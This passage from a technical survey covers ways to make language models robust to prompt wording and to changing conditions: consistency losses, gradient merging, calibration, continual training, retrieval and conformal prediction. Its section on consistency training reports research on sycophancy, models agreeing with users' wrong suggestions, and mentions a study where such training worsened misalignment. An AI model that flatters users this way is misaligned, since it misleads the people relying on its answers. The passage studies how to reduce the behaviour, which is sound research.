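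### Penalizing disagreement

Developers can also add a term to the loss that penalizes the model for treating equivalent prompts differently. One such method, PPCL, compares the model's output probabilities. As *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes it, the original version trains on a clean sentence and an altered copy. Sadrieh compared every pair of templates instead, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

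JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

Here p and q are the output distributions under two templates, m is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that MAUVE also uses. If one template gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4, the penalty is about 0.12 bits. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53 bits. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by giving the same wrong answer every time, so training still needs the ordinary loss as well.

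Another method, CoIN, acts on hidden states. It takes an example in one template, called the anchor, and compares it with the same example in another template and with two prompts that contain a different example. One of those two uses the anchor's template, so it looks similar but asks about something else. The added loss is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its paraphrase, and the sum covers the similarities s⁻ between the anchor and the other two prompts. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences. Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.8, while the other two prompts have 0.9 and 0.7. The loss is then 2.14, because the anchor is closer to a prompt with the same format than to one with the same meaning. Raising the paraphrase's similarity to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.32.

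### Merging the gradients of different phrasings

Sadrieh also compared the gradients from different templates. In Llama-1B, their average cosine similarity was 0.54, so they pointed in roughly the same direction, as gradients from different text domains often do. But for 57% of the weights in Llama-1B and 64% in Llama-8B, at least two templates pushed the weight in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their length.

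The 57% is less bad than it sounds, because if the directions for five templates were random, at least two would differ on 94% of the weights. Five gradients of equal length with a similarity of 0.54 would also lose roughly a fifth when combined. This loss could even be useful, since the part that cancels is where the templates disagree.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these disagreements weight by weight:

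1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of its gradient values to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values with that sign, ignoring the zeros.

Suppose three templates give these gradients for five weights. The value that each template loses in the first step is in brackets.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
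|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.6 | −0.5 | (0.1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Template B | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | (0.1) | −0.4 |
| Template C | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 | (−0.2) |
| Plain average | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |

The methods give the same result on weight 1, where there is no conflict. On weight 2, Prompt-TIES discards the positive value and takes a step twice as large. On weight 4, template A alone sets the size of the step, so the merged gradient is not always a compromise. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random in the first stage and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both need memory to store a separate gradient for each template.

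### What the comparison found

Each cell in the table gives the average score followed by the per-example variance. Sadrieh calculated the variance by measuring how much the score on each question varied across templates, then averaging over the questions that the model solved under at least one template.

| Training method | Llama-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
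| Several, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Several, one per batch | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| Several, all in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
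| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Shuffling several templates gave the highest average score on three of the four models. Compared with shuffling, Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% on Llama-1B and 55% on Qwen3-0.6B, but lowered the average score by 2.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

The measured size of that improvement depends on the scoring. If a question counts as solved only when some template produces the exact reference answer, the reductions shrink to 21% and 40%. When Sadrieh had the models rank the answer options instead of writing an answer, the reductions were 8% and 2%. Ranking can understate prompt sensitivity, but on Llama-8B, after training on shuffled templates, it showed about five times as much variance as the written answers did.

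A model can also be consistently wrong. Sadrieh took the six cause-and-effect questions on which the shuffled Llama-1B's answers varied most and gave them to the Prompt-TIES version under the same seven templates. The Prompt-TIES version was right 29 times out of 42, compared with 20 for the shuffled version, though this choice of questions favoured it. It gave the same answer under every template to four of the six questions, including the wrong answer that a couple got engaged and, as a result, took some time apart.

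PPCL and CoIN mostly failed to carry over to new tasks. On familiar tasks, PPCL brought Llama-1B's output distributions closer together than shuffling did, with a divergence of 0.024 against 0.032. On new tasks, PPCL's divergence was higher than shuffling's, at 0.088 against 0.084. CoIN grouped hidden states by meaning when the correct answer followed the prompt, as it does in training, but had little or no advantage when the prompt stood alone. Moving the contrastive loss to the end of the prompt fixed the grouping but did not improve the scores. PPCL did give Llama-8B the lowest variance of any method, so it can work on some models.

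Prompt-TIES lost most of its advantage on the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh suggests that the adapters caused this, because earlier work found that separately trained adapters don't share a common set of directions. But his gradients all came from the same adapter, so that finding may not apply. The larger models also had less variance to remove, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and adapters.

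The models remained quite sensitive to wording under every method. The gap between the best and worst templates was 34–57% of the average score, depending on the model.

### Would careful tuning do as well?

Prompt-TIES borrows from methods for training one model on several tasks. Sadrieh cites large studies that found that properly tuned ordinary training matches specialized multi-task optimizers, and that the optimizers' reported gains came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. In response, he says he trained several competitive baselines and found similar evidence.

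That reply concedes the point about accuracy, where ordinary training on shuffled templates did best. It is less complete on variance. Sadrieh chose the learning rate for ordinary training using single-template runs, so the multi-template baselines might have done better with their own search. Prompt-TIES didn't get its own search either, and he set the weight of the PPCL penalty using tests on one model. His significance tests resample the test questions but not the training runs, so they don't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated.

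The best way to schedule templates during training seems unsettled. Sadrieh's thesis recommends shuffling them, while Sadrieh and Štefánik favour putting one template in each batch, although both studies used the same four models and nearly the same data. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's runs, the one-template schedule raised Llama-1B's score on the worst template from 21.0 to 36.3. Both studies find that training on several templates helps, and this shared finding is more reliable than either study's ranking of the schedules.

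### Consistency training in larger models

Evidence from larger models comes mainly from work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. One of their methods, bias-augmented consistency training, has three steps:

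1. Ask the model a question without any suggestion and record its answer.
2. Add a sentence in which the user says they prefer a wrong option.
3. Fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the altered prompt.

Unlike inoculation prompting, this method trains the model to give its usual reply to a prompt that invites a bad one. Because the model writes these replies itself, nobody has to supply correct answers, and the training data are never older than the model. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 instead gave worse results on nearly every model.

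After consistency training, all the models resisted wrong suggestions more often with no loss on MMLU, and the two 27-billion-parameter models improved on it by about two standard errors. A second method, which matches hidden states instead of words, reduced sycophancy about equally well. These results are encouraging for larger models, but they may not apply to new templates, which change a prompt differently from an added opinion, or to models newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

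The method can also entrench existing faults, because the model's own answer becomes the target. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study in which consistency training worsened existing misalignment.

The model may learn something narrower than indifference to opinions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four versions of the method. They always put the user's suggestion before the question in training, then moved it in the tests. With the hidden-state method, Llama followed 82% fewer wrong suggestions when they came before the answer options, but only 17% fewer when they came after. They had matched the two sets for how often the original model followed them. When they instead varied the position in training, the effect extended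 to suggestions at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it was halved for suggestions at the start.

They also found that a model can seem robust simply because it favors one answer. One version of Gemma answered "D" to 54% of questions with no suggestion in them, and a model with that bias appears to resist any suggestion that names another letter.

### Correcting the probabilities

A developer who can't retrain a model may still be able to correct its output. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which estimates how much a prompt favours each label before the model sees any real input. The method averages each label's probability across three inputs without content: "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. As *RBCorr* (2026) explains, the correction divides each label's probability for the real input by that label's average. The results must then be rescaled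 to add up to 1.

Suppose a model labels a film review as positive or negative, and two wordings of the instruction lead to opposite answers. Each cell gives the values for positive and negative.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input without content | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Real review | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| After dividing | 0.86 / 1.33 | 0.75 / 1.17 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 0.61 |

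Both wordings now give the same answer, negative. They agree exactly because each wording shifts the odds by the same factor for the empty input and the real review. With real prompts, the match is less exact. Calibration applies one correction to every question under a template, so it cannot remove effects specific to one combination of template and question. By Sadrieh's measure, such effects account for more than half of the variation.

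An empty input can also carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that if a task asks whether one sentence follows from another, and both are "N/A", the model may reasonably answer "yes". The correction then wrongly penalizes that answer. Batch Calibration avoids this by estimating the bias from the model's average predictions on a batch of real inputs. But if most reviews in a batch really are positive, the method may wrongly treat that as bias.

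### Correcting a preference for one option

In multiple-choice questions, a model may favour an answer because it comes first or is labelled A. PriDe, a 2024 method that Sadrieh reviews, estimates this preference by rearranging the options in a few questions.

Suppose a model choosing between Paris and Lyon favours Paris by 6 to 1 when Paris is option A. When the options are swapped, it favours Lyon, now option A, by 1.5 to 1. If position and content each multiply the odds, multiplying the two results cancels the effect of content and leaves 9, the square of the advantage of being option A. That advantage is therefore 3 to 1, and the model's preference for Paris itself is 6/3, or 2 to 1. A developer can then divide the odds for option A by 3 on other questions without asking each one twice. This works only if the preference for A is similar across questions.

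### Voting over several phrasings

Voting means asking the same question in several phrasings and taking the most common answer, so it needs no access to the model's probabilities. It makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly under 80% of phrasings, a majority of five randomly chosen phrasings will be right about 94% of the time. If it is right under only 40%, voting lowers its chance of being right to about 32%.

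Asking a question in five phrasings takes five model calls, or six if a model writes the paraphrases. A service that handles a million questions a day would make five or six million calls. Training on several templates takes more computation at first (six to ten hours per run in Sadrieh's experiments) but adds none for each answer.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested both approaches on models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Averaging the scores over five extra paraphrases reduced errors and contradictions for every model tested, but many contradictions remained. Training the models to vary less also improved results substantially, without the extra calls that averaging requires. These models produce scores, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

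### When wording should matter

Every method so far requires someone to decide which prompts should get the same answer. Sadrieh removed templates that changed the task, and used PPCL and CoIN only with templates that shared the same expected answer. This decision is harder in conversation. A parent who asks what to do about a child's temperature of 39 degrees and a doctor who asks about managing fever in a four-year-old need the same facts explained differently. Penalizing every difference between the two replies would make at least one of them worse.

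*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent, but notes that much of their power comes from working out who the user is and responding accordingly. Models should therefore be trained to answer consistently only across chosen sets of prompts, such as those where the user's group has no bearing on the answer.

Consistency training can also make it harder for a user to correct a model's mistakes. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong without help and added a suggestion that named either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before consistency training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

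Following the suggestions was rarely useful in training, because only about 20% of them were correct, while a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. Gupta and colleagues tried using the known answers to choose better training targets, but this mostly weakened the training's overall effect, and the models again followed more suggestions, both right and wrong. They cite a more promising 2026 study that used reinforcement learning, made half of the suggestions correct, and rewarded correct answers instead of consistent ones. Its models still performed well when the suggestion was right.

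## How can a model adapt to conditions that have really changed?

A model trained to ignore changes in wording will still give last year's tax threshold after parliament has raised it. When monitoring shows that the subject, the users or the right answers have changed, the developer has to give the model new information through more training or in the prompt. If that isn't possible, the operator can correct the system's confidence in its answers.

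### Continued training on recent text

Developers can keep training an existing model on each new batch of text instead of starting again. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM* on 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Their models had 1 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each one on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then on a fixed number from each later release, in order.

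To limit forgetting, they replayed older text. If a share α of the tokens at step t comes from the new release, and the earlier releases divide the rest equally, the model minimizes

L = α · L_new + (1 − α) / (t − 1) · Σ L_old

where the sum runs over the t − 1 earlier releases and each L is the usual next-token loss. With α at one half, the 101st step takes half its tokens from the new release and 0.5% from each of the others.

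The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years, seven times in all. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Each figure is the model's loss minus the loss of a model trained on all the releases together, so lower is better, and 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher.

| Training | Total tokens | Older text | Current text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
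| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Same, with a learning rate that falls over the years | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares from every release | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Seven models from scratch | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Continual training on half new and half replayed data, with a falling learning rate, did about as well as repeated retraining. It took 2.6 times less computation because it avoided starting again seven times. However, the last of the seven retrained models used only 220 billion tokens, and a continually trained model given the same total did not match it.

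The best amount of old text to replay depends on the subject. For questions about mathematics, replaying half lowered the loss on current text from 0.030 to −0.008, and equal shares lowered it to −0.025. For the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the same two changes raised the loss from −0.002 to 0.032 and 0.119 respectively, because many of the older pages predate the library.

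No method did well on later text, so the updates have to continue indefinitely. The tests on dated text measured only perplexity, because Li and colleagues found accuracy-based versions too noisy. A lower loss on recent pages doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly answer a question about a recent event.

### Putting new facts in the prompt

Some facts change several times, and the old answers stay right for questions about the past. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a benchmark of such facts from January 2024 to October 2025. In one example, the title of world's richest person passes between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. A question may be about who held it on 20 August 2025, at any time in 2024, or in March 2014.

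Knowledge editing, which changes a small set of weights to replace one fact, works poorly for these questions because it overwrites the earlier answer. Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the weights unchanged and uses software to search an up-to-date collection and put the most relevant passages in the prompt. But Liu and colleagues report that ordinary retrieval also struggled on their benchmark, as did several training methods. Retrieval probably struggled partly because embeddings represent dates poorly, so a search may return a passage about the right subject from the wrong year.

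Their own method, Chronos, scores each dated record by

score = a · similarity + (1 − a) · exp(−Δ / τ)

where Δ is the time between the record and the period in the question, τ sets how quickly the score fades, and a balances the two parts. This can go wrong by itself. Musk regained the title on 8 June 2024 and still held it on 20 August 2025, 438 days later. Ellison took it on 10 September 2025, only 21 days after the date in the question, so the time score favours Ellison's record. Chronos then arranges the retrieved records in order of date, which lets the model see who held the title on the day, provided that the search returned the older record at all.

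### Training on the questions themselves

In test-time training, a model takes a few gradient steps on the inputs it has to answer, without seeing any correct answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, minimize the perplexity of the prompt x, multiplied by a weight S(x):

loss = S(x) · exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

The sum covers all T tokens of the prompt. S(x) is zero for prompts with a perplexity below about 20, which the model already predicts well. Above that, it grows in proportion to the perplexity. The training changes only an adapter.

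As with two domains of text, training on a question helps with its answer only if the dot product of their gradients is positive. Hu and colleagues found that this dot product was positive or zero in 98.75% of the batches they checked, using Llama-3.1-8B and questions from four specialist subjects.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on those subjects. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. In the third column, the model trained on the whole set of questions before the test. In the fourth, it answered questions as they arrived and updated its weights after every hundred. The last column shows Tent, an older method that trains a model to be more certain of its own predictions.

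| Subject | No adaptation | All questions first | As questions arrive | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 | 0.078 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.007 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.037 |

Tent's collapse shows that training on unlabelled data can fail badly, because a model can become more certain without being right. The new method avoided this, but its gains in medicine and finance were only about 5–6% when the model had to answer questions as they arrived, as a deployed assistant does. Even when Llama-2-13B was given all the questions first, its finance score rose by only 16%, from 0.238 to 0.276, which is short of the gain of at least 20% that the paper claims for specialist subjects.

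Shared wording is also a weak measure of knowledge, because a model could raise its score by learning the data set's style. On school mathematics, where only the exact answer counts, the gains ranged from half a point for Qwen2.5-7B to 13 points for Llama-3.2-3B. A 13-point gain from reading questions without answers is surprising, and I would want to see an independent replication before relying on it.

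For 5,000 questions, training on all of them first took 4,772 backward passes, while updating as they arrived took 1,514. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as reading the prompt once or twice more, which is manageable for short questions. The operator also has to store and serve a changing adapter, and probably a separate one for each group of users.

The weighting creates another risk, because gibberish and badly garbled text have high perplexity. A prompt with a perplexity of 200 gets ten times the weight of one just above the cutoff, and someone could send such prompts on purpose. Also, training on a question about the new tax threshold cannot teach the model the answer, because the question doesn't contain it.

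*CAO-LLM*, a 2026 workshop proposal, combines several of these steps. It monitors a model's internal representations for drift, adjusts the weights while trying to prevent forgetting, and then chooses a strategy for each input at test time. According to its abstract, the method consistently improves Qwen2.5 models on 12 benchmarks in fields such as medicine, code and mathematics, but the abstract gives no figures for the gains, the rate of false alarms or the computing required. Moving between these fields is also an abrupt change, so success there would not show that the method can keep up with facts that change gradually.

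### Adjusting confidence with conformal prediction

An operator who can't give the model the missing knowledge may still be able to show when its answers are unreliable. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, it works like this:

1. Give the model 100 questions with known answers, the calibration set. The error score for each is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
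2. Sort the scores and take the 91st smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. An unsure model therefore produces larger sets.

The threshold is the 91st score because the new question brings the total to 101 scores, and 90% of 101 is 90.9, which rounds up to 91. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st is then at least 91/101, or 90.1%, however bad the model is.

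The argument fails when the new questions differ from the calibration questions. Suppose 80 of the calibration questions were easy and 20 were hard, and every hard question had a higher error score than every easy one. The 91st smallest score is then the 11th smallest among the hard questions. If users now ask only hard questions, the set will contain the right answer about 52% of the time (11/21), even though the operator expects 90%.

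### Weighting the calibration examples

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, correct for this by giving more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. They turn all the prompts into embeddings and train a classifier to tell old from new. The weight of old question i is

wᵢ = [p(new | xᵢ) / p(old | xᵢ)] · (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

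The threshold is the smallest value q for which

(total weight of the scores up to q) / (Σ wⱼ + λ) ≥ 0.9

With all the weights and λ equal to 1, this is the ordinary method. In the example, an accurate classifier would give the easy questions a weight of 0 and the hard ones a weight of 5. The weights add up to 100, and λ brings the total to 101, so the scores up to the threshold need a combined weight of 90.9. Eighteen hard questions supply only 90, so the threshold moves up to the 19th smallest hard score, which covers about 19 in 21 new questions, or 90%.

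The method needs a sample of the new questions but not their answers. The weights depend on the new prompts as a group, although Lin and colleagues describe the weights as reflecting closeness to the test prompt. All the new prompts share one threshold.

They tested 16 open models on MMLU, calibrating on one of 17 subject areas and testing on another, for 272 combinations per model. With the ordinary method, every model had some combinations with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half were below 90%. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model but also made the sets somewhat larger. The paper shows these results only in charts.

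Larger sets contain the right answer more often even if the weights are poor. Lin and colleagues reply that coverage rose most where it had been lowest, but a stricter threshold for every subject would have a similar effect, because coverage already at 97% can rise by only three percentage points. A better control would enlarge the ordinary method's sets to the same average size and then compare coverage.

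The method's guarantee is also weaker than the ordinary one. Coverage can fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the new error scores differ from the old ones, and nobody can measure that difference without the new answers. The proof requires λ to be at least as large as the largest weight, which is 5 in the example, but the experiments set λ to 1. If the old questions hardly resemble the new ones, their weights become tiny. With λ at 1, the method returns every option once the weights add up to less than 9.

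The method cannot correct for concept shift. If people ask the same tax questions after the law changes, the classifier cannot distinguish new prompts from old ones, so it leaves the weights near 1 even though the answers in the calibration set are out of date.

### Moving the threshold as results come in

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, add feedback. Their method weights past prompts by their similarity to each new prompt and relies more on the latest ones when nothing similar is available. After each answer, it also adjusts the error rate αₜ that it uses to set the next threshold:

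αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

The target miss rate is α, and errₜ is 1 if the error score exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With α at 10% and γ at 0.02, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.018, which makes the next threshold more cautious. Each success raises αₜ by 0.002, so nine successes offset one miss.

After T answers, the average miss rate must be within

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

of the target. With these settings, the limit is 46/T. It is 2 percentage points after 2,300 answers but 46 points after 100, so it promises almost nothing in the period just after a shift. It is also the same whatever weights the method uses. The similarity weights therefore contribute nothing to the long-run guarantee, as Opoku and Banahene acknowledge.

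Their results on synthetic data show the same division of labour. "After a shift" covers the first 150 answers after each change in conditions.

| Method | Overall miss rate | After a shift | Worst run of 120 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the feedback | 12.1% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Equal weights on recent prompts, with feedback | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
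| DtACI, an earlier method that combines several values of γ | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

Even with feedback, the miss rate in the worst run was nearly twice the target. A second bound covers individual prompts, but only for a fixed αₜ. An operator can't calculate this bound because it contains an unknown constant for how quickly risk changes as prompts become less alike.

The weights added little on real model outputs either. Opoku and Banahene suggest that embeddings group prompts by topic, and that topic is a poor guide to whether the model will be wrong. Their method's practical advantage is that nobody has to choose how many recent prompts to use, and it always did better than the worst fixed number.

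### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access to the weights | Data needed | Computing time | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Yes | Recent and old text | Billions of tokens per update | Outdated knowledge, new subjects and styles |
| Retrieval | No | An up-to-date collection | A search and a longer prompt each time | Facts in the collection |
| Test-time training | Yes | New prompts | Up to one backward pass per prompt | Unfamiliar vocabulary and style |
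| Weighted conformal prediction | No, but needs answer probabilities | Old questions with answers, new prompts | One small classifier | Overconfidence, if some old questions resemble the new ones |
| Threshold with feedback | No, but needs an error score | A verdict on every new answer | Very little | The long-run miss rate, even when right answers change |

Retrieval is the obvious choice for a new tax threshold, because one document contains the answer and the developer can replace it next year. There is more reason to train the model when a new population writes in an unfamiliar dialect, since no single document would help. The feedback method works best when each answer can be checked soon after it is given, for example by running a program's tests.

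The last two methods cannot supply missing knowledge. When Opoku and Banahene applied theirs to Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, the model answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, but it was so confident in its worst errors that the threshold had to be close to 1. The system met its 90% target, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the questions for abstention, retrieval or human review, so the model answered almost none of them by itself.
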